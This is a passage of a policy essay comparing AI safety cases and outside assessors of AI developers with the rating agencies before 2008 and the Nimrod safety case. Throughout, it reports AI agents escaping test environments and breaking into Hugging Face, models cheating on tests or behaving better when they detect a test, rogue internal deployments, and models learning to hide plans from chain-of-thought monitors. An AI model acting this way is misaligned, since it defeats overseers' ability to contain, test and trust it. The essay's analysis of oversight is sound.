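Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the safety case method itself is flawed. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she notes that certification regimes differ greatly in how they decide that a risk is acceptable and on what evidence. She objects to safety cases because they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is safe. In the System Safety Mailing List's *NYTimes* thread (2014), the engineer Andrew Rae summarised her further argument that the regulator adopts the mindset of the people presenting the evidence instead of acting as their adversary.

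The Nimrod fits this account well. The MIT Energy Initiative essay *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses it as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which staff write elaborate arguments and do little to make them true. However, people believed the aircraft was safe before they wrote the safety case, and they could have filled in a checklist just as carelessly. A specific rule has one advantage even when staff are careless, because an inspector can see whether a hot pipe near a fuel line has a cover without judging the whole aircraft.

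Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, replied on the mailing list by asking why civil aviation's designated representatives did not suffer badly from the same bias. These are engineers, often employed by manufacturers, whom the American regulator authorises to approve designs on its behalf. His question gives good reason to doubt that arguing for safety always distorts judgment, though aviation also has detailed design rules, which may be what protects those engineers from bias. A contributor to the System Safety Mailing List's *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* thread had watched companies present the same evidence for the same equipment under both kinds of regime and saw no systematic bias among the assessors. This is one practitioner's experience, and people who share a bias have difficulty noticing it.

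Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety engineering, think some of the objections rest on false premises, such as the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Defenders of safety cases usually propose to reduce it by changing how the document is written and reviewed, such as by having the writers search for defeaters and record them, having someone independent try to break the argument, and having the organisation revise it whenever the system or the evidence changes.

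Safety cases are also poor at expressing uncertainty, a criticism that the 2018 study of practitioners lists beside Leveson's. Suppose a safety case's top claim needs ten supporting claims to be true, and its writers are 95% sure of each. If their doubts are independent, they should be only about 60% sure of the top claim, although a reader who checks the ten claims one by one may find each of them convincing. Conversely, a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is badly flawed, as a message in the System Safety Mailing List's *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* thread (2014) points out. A regulator who rejects a bad safety case has learned that the argument fails, but not that the system is dangerous.

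### From proposals to practice in AI

In 2024, safety cases for advanced AI were mainly a proposal. Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI recommended them for both self-regulation by companies and government regulation, and set out what still had to happen before safety cases could substantially inform decisions. In 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan still described the debate as "nascent" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

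OpenAI moved towards using safety cases in September 2026, after the incident in which a model in training reached a public chatbot. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", but conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

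The guidelines divide the argument into three parts:

- alignment training, which should make the model less likely to misbehave;
- containment, which should keep it inside its test environment;
- monitoring, which should detect misbehaviour quickly enough to stop it.

For each part, OpenAI listed measures that could supply evidence. Under alignment, developers would track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and set thresholds that block progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under containment, they would use partly trained versions of the model to attack the environment and find gaps, and keep unalterable records of what agents did.

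In the September incident, the run continued for more than two hours after the monitor raised an alert. A safety case therefore needs to show that somebody will act on an alert, in addition to showing that the isolation and the monitor work. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a run pauses automatically if staff do not respond to a priority alert within a set time.

### Who challenges the argument

OpenAI's review procedure, described in 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, contains the main remedies for confirmation bias. A member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can see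 the documents, and auditors are to have enough access to check them. If a new discovery, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, OpenAI would start a plan to pause every affected run.

On paper, this is much stronger than the Nimrod process. Under it, a dissenter who read the Nimrod hazard list would have seen that H73 was open, and the ministry's team would have had to answer. But the dissenter works for the company, and the people with vetoes are executives of a business that needs new models. A dissent report also helps only if its author thinks of the question that the training team missed. A committee at Citigroup reviewed the liquidity puts but asked only about defaults.

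The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he worries about the habit of listing risks and answering each one, presumably because such an argument covers only the dangers that somebody has listed. He would also add the board and technical staff to those who can stop a run, and would treat attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when the safeguards prevent it. A company that records only successful escapes may interpret a year of narrowly failed escapes as a year of safety, much as the RAF interpreted the Nimrod's 30 years.

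The September guidelines covered only training, not employees' use of a model or its public release. In November OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before it could go to outside customers. It also uses teams of its strongest models to keep attacking its training environment. OpenAI said the new requirements gave it "greater confidence to safely move forward", but did not express that confidence as a probability. A precise figure would not necessarily have been more informative. AIG's loss model gave a very precise figure for its swaps on CDOs, and that figure proved badly wrong.

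The monitoring part of the argument may be getting weaker. Monitors can read a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes while working, and may catch it planning to cheat. OpenAI's guidelines keep this reasoning hidden from the automated graders that reward the model, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning could learn to conceal its plans. But in October, three former OpenAI safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor this way. If they are right, a safety case that relied on this evidence for one model may fail for the next, even if every safeguard stays in place.

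OpenAI had dismissed all three the week before, including Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme. The three argued that their sudden dismissal would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI replied that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's internal investigation. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who became more cautious would write weaker dissent reports. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts to place outside safety assessors within the company.

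## Outside assessors of AI developers, and who pays them

OpenAI's plan to place outside safety assessors within the company would give it critics it doesn't employ. Before 2008, banks also had outside critics in the rating agencies, but the banks chose which agency to hire and paid its fee. AI developers mostly choose their outside assessors too, deciding who may test a model before release and on what terms. An assessor who wants to test the next model needs the developer's permission again.

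### Access on the developer's terms

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. His testimony does not show that METR softened a finding, and METR had already published its result that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested.

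Assessors of AI developers are under more pressure to be lenient because there are so few large developers. An auditor with 50 equal clients loses 2% of its income if a harsh report drives one away, but an assessor with four equal clients loses 25%. Donations can reduce the dependence on fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that philanthropy has filled part of the funding gap, but they consider it too small and unpredictable to rely on. A charity that takes no fee still needs the developer to give it access to the model.

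Assessors can test public products without asking the developer for access, but they may need legal protection to do so. Speakers at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* discussed "safe harbors" for this purpose. These would not help assessors test models that a company uses only internally.

Assessors describe a market without common rules in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article by Fathom, an American non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI. Rumman Chowdhury, whose company tests AI products for businesses, says that "a hundred percent of the time" she has to work out with the client what a good result would be. Banks could design CDOs to fit Moody's published method, whereas her clients help write the standard itself. This may be the only sensible way to test a new product, but it makes one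 assessor's results hard to compare with another's. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, adds that clients cannot tell which assessors are competent.

The White House accord that six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026 provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* says the executives endorsed self-regulation over government oversight.

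### California's two laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said the industry could not "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Both laws still allow a developer to choose and pay its auditor.

The first law, SB 813, requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), they may charge the company they assess reasonable market rates but may not accept any payment that depends on the result. This avoids a flaw in the rating market, where agencies often got their fee only if the deal closed, but a developer could still hire a more lenient assessor the next year.

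SB 813 does not require developers to hire an assessor, but they may still want one because of lawsuits. If somebody claims that an AI system caused harm, an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under an early draft, according to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. That presumption would have worked rather like a low risk weight, lowering the expected cost of a release whether or not anyone believed the certificate. The final wording is weaker. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but calls the exact meaning unclear. An audit that listed faults the developer never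 repaired could just as easily help the person suing.

AB 1405, the auditor registry law, is stricter about who may do the work. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives these conditions:

- auditors cannot assess systems that they helped to design or run;
- they cannot have interests likely to impair their objectivity, although a reasonable audit fee does not count as one by itself;
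- they cannot assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit for the developer in the previous 12 months;
- they cannot seek or accept a job with the developer while the audit is under way.

An earlier draft of the law banned auditors from joining the developer for a year after the audit. The final version lets them join as soon as the audit ends, so an auditor who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to go easy on it. Moody's similarly lost many of its best analysts to the investment banks whose securities it rated.

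A covered audit checks the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so METR's tests of what a model can do may fall outside the law. The auditor must also describe any gaps in the evidence or access it received, which is more than the rating agencies had to do. But the report goes to the developer, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. A developer could keep a bad report private and hire another auditor. The first auditor must keep its records for ten years, however, and a court might later order their disclosure.

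Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which referred to AI agents working to defeat their developers' security protocols. The state must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 1, 2027, and open the registry that year.

The order also convened four experts, whose recommendations Newsom released on November 18. The experts called for mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under their proposal, the state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence. CalMatters reports that the panel also wants the state to consider assigning auditors to developers. The recommendations are not yet law, and legislators could not introduce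 new bills until December 7.

### The argument against paid referees

Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts, has long argued for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the safety results it wants and licenses private bodies to check that AI developers achieve them. Developers must buy oversight from one of these bodies. Supporters argue that private bodies understand the technology better than public agencies do, and that competition will push them to improve and update their methods.

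AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. Verifiers would then compete to give developers what they want, and a developer with a model ready for release may want speed and a favourable verdict more than accuracy. Moody's lost business to this kind of competition when it tightened its standards for commercial property bonds.

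The essay finds this flaw in several schemes. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme with up to five approved organisations, whose certificates would help companies in court but not fully shield them. Reporting to the government makes a bad result harder to hide, but the developer still chooses the verifier. The essay's account of SB 813 is out of date. It describes a failed bill with a liability shield, and California has since passed a version without one.

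Financial auditing is the best counterexample to the worry about assessors paid by their clients, since companies pay their own auditors and investors still rely on the results. But Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, also earned millions from it in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud. Fathom describes how shared accounting standards, licensing and a public oversight board support auditing, with stricter rules after Enron collapsed. AI assessors so far have few of these supports. Payment by the client may be tolerable where other rules penalize leniency, so there is more reason to worry about it in AI than in accounting.

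### Would insurers do better?

The essay's alternative is to require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the danger loses its own money paying the claims, whereas a rating agency lost only its reputation if a bond failed.

After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to both inspect and insure steam boilers. It became the first TÜV, a type of inspection body that still tests cars and medical devices. The arrangement suited boilers because there were many of them and one explosion did not cause others, so inspectors could learn from each failure.

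AIG is a much less encouraging example. It had a reason to estimate the losses on its swaps correctly because it would bear them, but it had no data on the event that mattered.

An AI insurer could make the same mistake for years without noticing. Suppose it covers a developer for claims of up to $1 billion and puts the chance of a full claim at one in 1,000 each year. It would expect to break even by charging $1 million a year. If the true chance is one in 50, it should charge $20 million, but it still has about an 82% chance of going ten years without a claim. Developers that must buy insurance will tend to choose the cheapest policy, and the insurer with the lowest estimate of the risk can offer it. This resembles rating shopping, except that an insurer that underestimates the risk eventually loses money on claims.

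An insurer whose policy limit is $1 billion also has no financial reason to care about the other $99 billion of damage from a $100 billion accident. Koivula and Tlaie think insurance could reward careful assessment, but they warn that AI risks, unlike car accidents, may be global and systemic. One flaw could produce claims against many policies at once, as falling house prices did for AIG.

A regulated insurer of AI developers could more easily avoid some of AIG's failings, since it would have reserves and would pay only after actual harm. Insurance also seems more promising for moderate, repeated harms, such as AI agents breaking into outside companies during tests, than for an unprecedented catastrophe.

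It only works if courts hold developers responsible for the damage. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, and the outcome may show whether developers have much liability to insure. Brown's request is for a different kind of insurance, which would cover assessors against their own mistakes. That might bring more assessors into the market, but it would also shift part of the cost of a careless assessment to the insurer.

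### The critique of evaluation organisations

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, the essay by an adviser to ControlAI, objects to more than fees. It argues that evaluators cannot be independent while they need developers' permission to use their models, and that they end up helping with the companies' public relations. It also points to staff who move between evaluators and developers, and to friendships in a small professional community. As a result, it argues, evaluators may sometimes have reasons to side with developers against regulation.

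Apollo Research's published plan for reducing risk through evaluations assumes that laws will require outside audits and action when the results are bad. The essay replies that no such laws exist. That is no longer quite true, since California's SB 1119 requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. But SB 813 does not require developers of advanced models to undergo outside audits or to act on bad results.

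One reader answered that critics should look at what evaluators decide, not whom they know. Financial regulators also hire from Wall Street, because few other people understand the business. The author replied that personal ties are still evidence, even if a single friendship proves little. Both points seem right, but METR's unflattering report on Sol is the kind of evidence the reader asked for, and it counts in METR's favour. A third participant suggested that a competent evaluator from outside this community would be valuable either way.

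The best reply to the essay's larger argument is still that evaluators help make later laws possible, and drug regulation is a precedent. In 1962, after a disaster and decades of weaker rules, American drug regulators gained the power to demand proof that medicines work, as well as proof of safety. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026), calls the California laws a first step towards audit requirements. Newsom's panel gave this view some support by recommending mandatory testing ten weeks after he signed them. But the panel was also responding to a series of AI break-ins, so it might have recommended the same thing without any evaluators.

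### Public auditors and pooled money

Other industries differ in how they divide auditing between governments and private firms. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine audit regimes, including those for aircraft certification, company accounts, medical software and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where accidents could harm many outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive, the information was sensitive and a few firms dominated the market.

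According to the paper, who selects the auditor matters as much as the fee. Private auditors usually want to be hired again, which pushes them towards leniency if the company selects them and towards good work if a public body does. Auditors who are public employees face less of this pressure, though governments are slower to hire and may lack expertise.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies run safety-critical tests of AI models, especially tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could check company governance and security, and test models from the outside, under public oversight. Their comparison of auditing regimes describes how each one works but doesn't measure which prevent more accidents, so it is weak evidence that public auditors would do better. They also suggest that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff, far more than the SEC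 assigned to the investment banks.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a way to keep private assessors without letting developers choose them. Developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and the fund would select and pay the assessors. A company spending $19 billion would contribute about $10 million, and one spending $100 billion would contribute $50 million, roughly what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate between companies and could report interference through a protected channel.

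This is close to Senator Franken's plan for credit ratings, which Congress reduced to a study. Developers could also stop contributing to a voluntary fund if they disliked its choices. With a compulsory fund, assessors would no longer depend on the developer's money, but they would still need access to the model. A compulsory fund would not have solved METR's problem with Sol either, since the model would have cheated no matter who paid.

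### How close this is to the rating market

| Feature | Ratings of mortgage securities before 2008 | Assessments of AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | The bank selling the bonds | Usually the developer |
| Customers | A few large banks, which kept coming back | A few large developers, which keep releasing models |
| Payment | By the bank, often only if the deal closed | By developers or donors; SB 813 bans fees tied to the result |
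| Access to evidence | The bank supplied the loan data | The developer supplies the model and sets the terms |
| Needed for a sale | Yes, for most CDOs and many investors | Not under SB 813 |
| Common scale | Letter grades | None |
| Evidence of leniency | Agencies lost business after becoming stricter | Testimony about pressure |

Without a common scale, the public cannot distinguish excellent safety practices from mediocre ones, a complaint made in a Fortune commentary in August. But the lack of a scale also keeps funds and regulators from relying on an AI assessment as automatically as they relied on an AAA rating.

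Mandatory testing could change this, because developers would then need an assessment before release, much as banks needed ratings to sell CDOs. If developers could still choose the assessor, the market for assessments would resemble the market for credit ratings more closely than it does now. The panel's suggestion that the state assign auditors is therefore important, although the panel only asked California to consider it.

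## Where the comparison between 2008 and AI certification holds and fails

Several writers on AI policy have compared AI assessors with the rating agencies. The policy analyst Keller Scholl makes the fullest comparison in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. He stresses that an agency lost business at once if it refused to give generous ratings, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who wrote the AI Frontiers essay on referees, also compares the two and credits earlier critics. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, warns that AI companies could likewise shop for lenient assessors, and wants companies and governments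 to pool the funding for assessments. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also favours pooled funding, with neither developers nor assessors running the fund.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, accept the example of the credit rating agencies but attribute their failure to missing oversight. The law shielded the agencies from liability, and no government body formally supervised them. Hadfield and Clark would let governments suspend or revoke an AI assessor's licence. They also expect supervision to become easier, since officials might watch five or ten assessors instead of 1,000 companies. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, so officials would have about as many assessors to watch as there are developers. Weil adds that a government with enough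 expertise to supervise the assessors would need them much less.

This debate is mostly about who pays and supervises the assessor. The 2008 losses also depended on how much a good rating let a bank borrow and how little evidence supported the rating.

### Thresholds instead of a formula

The Basel rules used a formula to tie bank lending to estimated risk, so halving a risk weight doubled the loans that the same equity could support. AI developers' safety policies have no such formula, only capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. AI risk estimates also lack a common unit. The European Union's code of practice accepts a risk score, a matrix or a probability distribution, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

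A bank gained from every reduction in its risk estimates. An AI developer gains little from a lower score if its model is already far below a threshold, but near the threshold a single result can determine whether it must add a set of safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that linking thresholds to decisions may encourage artificially low estimates. Banks produced such estimates around the penalty for a fifth VaR breach. As Fortune points out, AI developers also decide what counts as passing, whereas regulators wrote the Basel formula.

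Without a formula, AI certification also sets no automatic limit on the scale of use. A bank that doubled its loans needed twice the capital. Once a developer has decided to release a model, the same test results may support its use by one million people or 500 million, unless the assessment states a limit.

Some proposals would put a price on AI risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a regular fee. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the investors' money goes towards the damage. Regulators could require a minimum amount of cover for a licence. Suppose the minimum is $10 billion. The developer would pay $500 million a year if investors demanded 5%, but $100 million if they thought the risk was small and accepted 1%. A reassuring estimate would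 then save the developer $400 million a year, which would bring its incentives much closer to those of banks under the capital rules. Unlike a rating agency, however, the investors would lose their own money if they were wrong. They would also have paid in advance, whereas AIG's customers in 2008 had to worry about whether it could pay.

*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) adapts VaR to AI risks, including legal ones such as privacy breaches. Companies can count fines and court cases, so the method suits legal risks better than catastrophes.

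### Too little data, or the wrong data

Mortgage models had plenty of loss data, but it came from years of rising house prices. Nobody has loss data for an AI catastrophe, which removes one source of false confidence. But each year without an AI catastrophe adds to a safe record, as the Nimrod's 30 years of flights did. Mortgages had such a record too, and GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI*, an article about AI companies' debts, recalls that it kept people from raising the alarm when lenders cut corners.

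Without losses to study, assessors must rely on tests, and a limited number of tests cannot establish that a harm is very rare. If a model passes *n* independent tests with no failures, an assessor can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean results, and showing a rate below one in a million takes 3 million. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates where this limit falls for a fixed testing budget. Above a certain rate of harm, a clean result on a benchmark of modest size is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure. Below that rate, no benchmark of feasible size can provide the required evidence of safety. A larger sample also doesn't help if the tests differ from real use, just as more mortgage data from the 1990s would not have revealed what happens when house prices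 fall nationwide. *Historical Failures in Quantified Risk Management*, an unsigned web page from the Delegation Risk Framework, draws this parallel between the 2008 models and AI tests that might miss a sudden jump in ability.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues for quantifying AI risk because numbers allow enforceable thresholds, show where experts disagree and give developers clearer feedback. Rough numbers can provide the first two benefits, but feedback requires comparing the numbers with outcomes. Banks could compare VaR with their results every trading day. AI developers could do something similar for common failures, such as agents escaping from test environments, but few seem to. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched practice.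 It also cites studies finding that even leading companies often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents.

Weil is more optimistic. Insurers covered satellite launches before any loss history existed, and from 1957 they covered American nuclear reactors that had never melted down. They only need to set a price at which they are willing to offer cover, and to set it high where there is little evidence. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives reasons for doubt. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and AI insurers often cannot see which models their customers run or whether those customers have the controls they claim.

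In 2009 the FSA recommended supervising rating agencies so that they would rate only securities for which a consistent rating was possible. Under a similar rule, an AI assessor that could not measure a risk would say so and give no verdict. METR said it could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but then reached a verdict from other evidence.

### Bonds, models and their designers

An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result, whereas a mortgage bond pays the same amount whether or not anyone is rating it. But the bankers who designed the bonds adapted them to the rating method, so a rating partly measured how well the bankers knew that method. AI developers can likewise train a model on tasks that resemble known tests, and *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, by Abdu and Jacobs, describes AI companies as key players in designing and marketing evaluations.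 *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for inspecting AI companies, recommends secure test environments where the developer cannot watch or influence the tests.

These precautions would limit what developers can do, but would not stop a model from recognising a test. A sceptical bond investor could also ignore the rating and study the loans, as traditional buyers of BBB tranches had done. One reader of Scholl's article objected that the agencies could read all of the loan data, while an AI assessor can certify only the small part of a model's activity that current tools can interpret.

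Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that one of its models lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while deceiving the people who oversee it. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the tests observed the model's behaviour in particular tasks, but the company was making a claim about abilities the model did not have. The outside reviewers also found it unclear which decisions the safety case was meant to support. They judged it by the standard for releasing a model, which is stricter than research requires, so their criticism applies mainly to using the document to justify a release.

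An AI model that behaves well only in tests looks safer than it is. Nobody has to design this deception, so regulators cannot prevent it with rules about the conduct of developers and assessors. Cheating on tests is a different problem because it makes a model look more capable than it is, which should make people more cautious. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that METR found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks in a May 2026 study.

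### Shared mistakes

The rating agencies made the same mistake about CDOs, so an investor who checked three ratings learned little more than from checking one. According to Jefferson Public Radio, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 that urged developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. Extra AI assessors help only if they use different methods, because they would have the same problem as the rating agencies if they all relied on one flawed test.

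Developers have already made a common mistake about isolation, which failed at four large companies in 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that even years of continuous monitoring could miss weaknesses shared across the industry, such as unknown faults in widely used open-source code.

In finance, the shared mistake was so damaging because firms owned the same assets and had to sell them at the same time. AI has no close equivalent to these forced sales, but a single model can serve thousands of organisations. Westword's *Colorado just blinked on AI and we're going to pay for it* warns that lenders, insurers and employers buy decision software from the same suppliers, so any errors would appear "everywhere at once". The column is by the founder of a website that rates companies' openness about AI, who has a product to promote, and it is about loans, insurance claims and jobs, not catastrophes.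 The mechanism is still plausible, and more direct than a fall in bond prices. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can also correct or withdraw it for every customer at once, which no bank could do with a bad bond, though not if it has published the model for others to run.

Credit ratings and AI tests can also become less informative when most results are near the top of the scale. Moody's gave its top grade to most mortgage-backed securities, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that many advanced AI models now score highly on routine hacking tests. The AI scores are less likely to give false reassurance, because a high score on a hacking test is a sign of danger.

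### Warnings and restraint

Moody's began downgrading subprime securities in large numbers only after the market had been falling for months. AI developers, by contrast, have published alarming results before release and acted on them. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra and shelved its successor. These decisions are the clearest difference from 2008 and the best reason not to treat AI evaluations as a repeat of the AAA rating.

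Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos in the spring of 2026 because of its hacking ability. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, points out that the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives. A bad AI evaluation usually binds nobody outside the company that built the model, whereas a downgrade by Moody's forced some investors to react because their rules referred to ratings.

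Developers may also find it easier to report danger than banks did. A poor rating made a bond harder to sell, but a reputation for exceptional hacking skill may attract customers to a model, so publishing evidence of dangerous abilities is not necessarily against a developer's interest. GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint than Mythos, because Astra's tests had shown deception and unauthorised actions, which customers do not want.

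Warnings also help only if people act on them. A METR study in May, which followed a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without authorisation, according to Forkast. The study also found gaps in the companies' monitoring. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that the company was not monitoring adequately. UBS had similarly kept buying CDOs despite its own analysts' warnings.

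### Would developers release their models anyway?

Three of the big investment banks were more leveraged in 1998 than in 2006, so the ratings and risk models of the 2000s cannot explain all of the risk. Low interest rates would also have led investors to seek higher yields even if ratings had been stricter. AI developers similarly have strong commercial reasons to release a model regardless of its test results, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because rivals might not pause.

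Certificates may matter more to customers. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes outside verification as a way for companies to earn "a trusted signal" and legal clarity. The insurance company AIUC sells audits and cover for AI products to speed up their adoption, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*. AIUC uses simulated attacks to help insurers set prices where loss data are scarce, and aims to design its incentives to avoid the rating agencies' race to the bottom. CSIS fears that businesses will adopt AI more slowly because they cannot insure it. If these organisations are right, assessments could increase exposure mainly by persuading businesses to use a model more widely after its release. This wider use is a benefit if the assessment is accurate, but an inaccurate assessment would give businesses false reassurance.

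Customers' interests offer some protection against a bad assessment. Weil gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products for the manufacturers that pay it. He argues that this arrangement works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt. Much of the harm from advanced AI would fall on people other than the customers, and Scholl expects some customers to prefer a lenient assessor for that reason. Even self-interest may not be enough, since the buyers of CDOs before the 2008 crisis bore their own losses and still accepted the ratings.

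Tests could also lead lawmakers to tolerate more risk. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan worries that companies will test their models for show, to reassure the public, though she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replies that organisations often do the minimum when they test only to satisfy a law. So far California's lawmakers do not seem reassured, since they passed two audit laws in 2026.

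### Losses nobody can repay

In 2008 public money paid AIG's customers in full and the banking system survived, but the money did not restore the jobs and homes that households lost.

Some AI harms could be too large to repay. Weil notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and that an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court might award. Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure AI developers for a fee based on their risk, but concedes that governments are also judgment-proof against threats to human existence.

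This raises the standard an assessment should meet. If a catastrophe would cost $16 trillion, even a one in 1,000 chance of it has an expected cost of $16 billion. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance and estimates that an audit at the lowest would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors at that level take most of what the company tells them at face value. The paper treats the lowest level as the minimum for all advanced AI and aims for the second soon at the leading companies. The third seems very difficult to reach today, and the fourth, which would detect deliberate deception by the developer, seems infeasible. The paper warns that a very sceptical party would not rely on even a third-level audit when the stakes were very high. So a developer could now obtain an honest certificate that could not justify risking irreversible harm.

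Weil proposes making developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do after an accident. He would also let courts award extra damages for near misses. He expects the precautions that prevent ordinary accidents, such as stronger isolation, to reduce the most extreme risks too. His expectation is plausible for isolation, but it did not hold for banks, where managing to a VaR target could reduce common losses and increase rare ones.

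### Signs of false reassurance

In AI, false reassurance could increase exposure, including the number of users, what agents have permission to do, and how long they run without supervision. The most telling sign would be exposure growing after favourable results while the rate of serious incidents rises. The total number of incidents can mislead because it doesn't account for how much agents are used. If incidents triple, the rate per hour of agent work falls by a quarter when the hours quadruple but rises by half when they only double.

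| What to watch | What would suggest false reassurance | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Use after a favourable result | Companies give agents more freedom while serious incidents per hour rise | Companies detect or report more incidents |
| Results near a threshold | Many models score just below it, or developers raise it when a model gets close | New evidence justifies a higher threshold |
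| Choice of assessor | Developers replace critical assessors or keep their reports private | Cost, expertise or real security secrets |
| Behaviour outside tests | Models behave better in tests but not in monitored use | Users set harder tasks than testers do |
| Use of the assessment | Customers, insurers or courts rely on it for risks it did not cover | They have other evidence |
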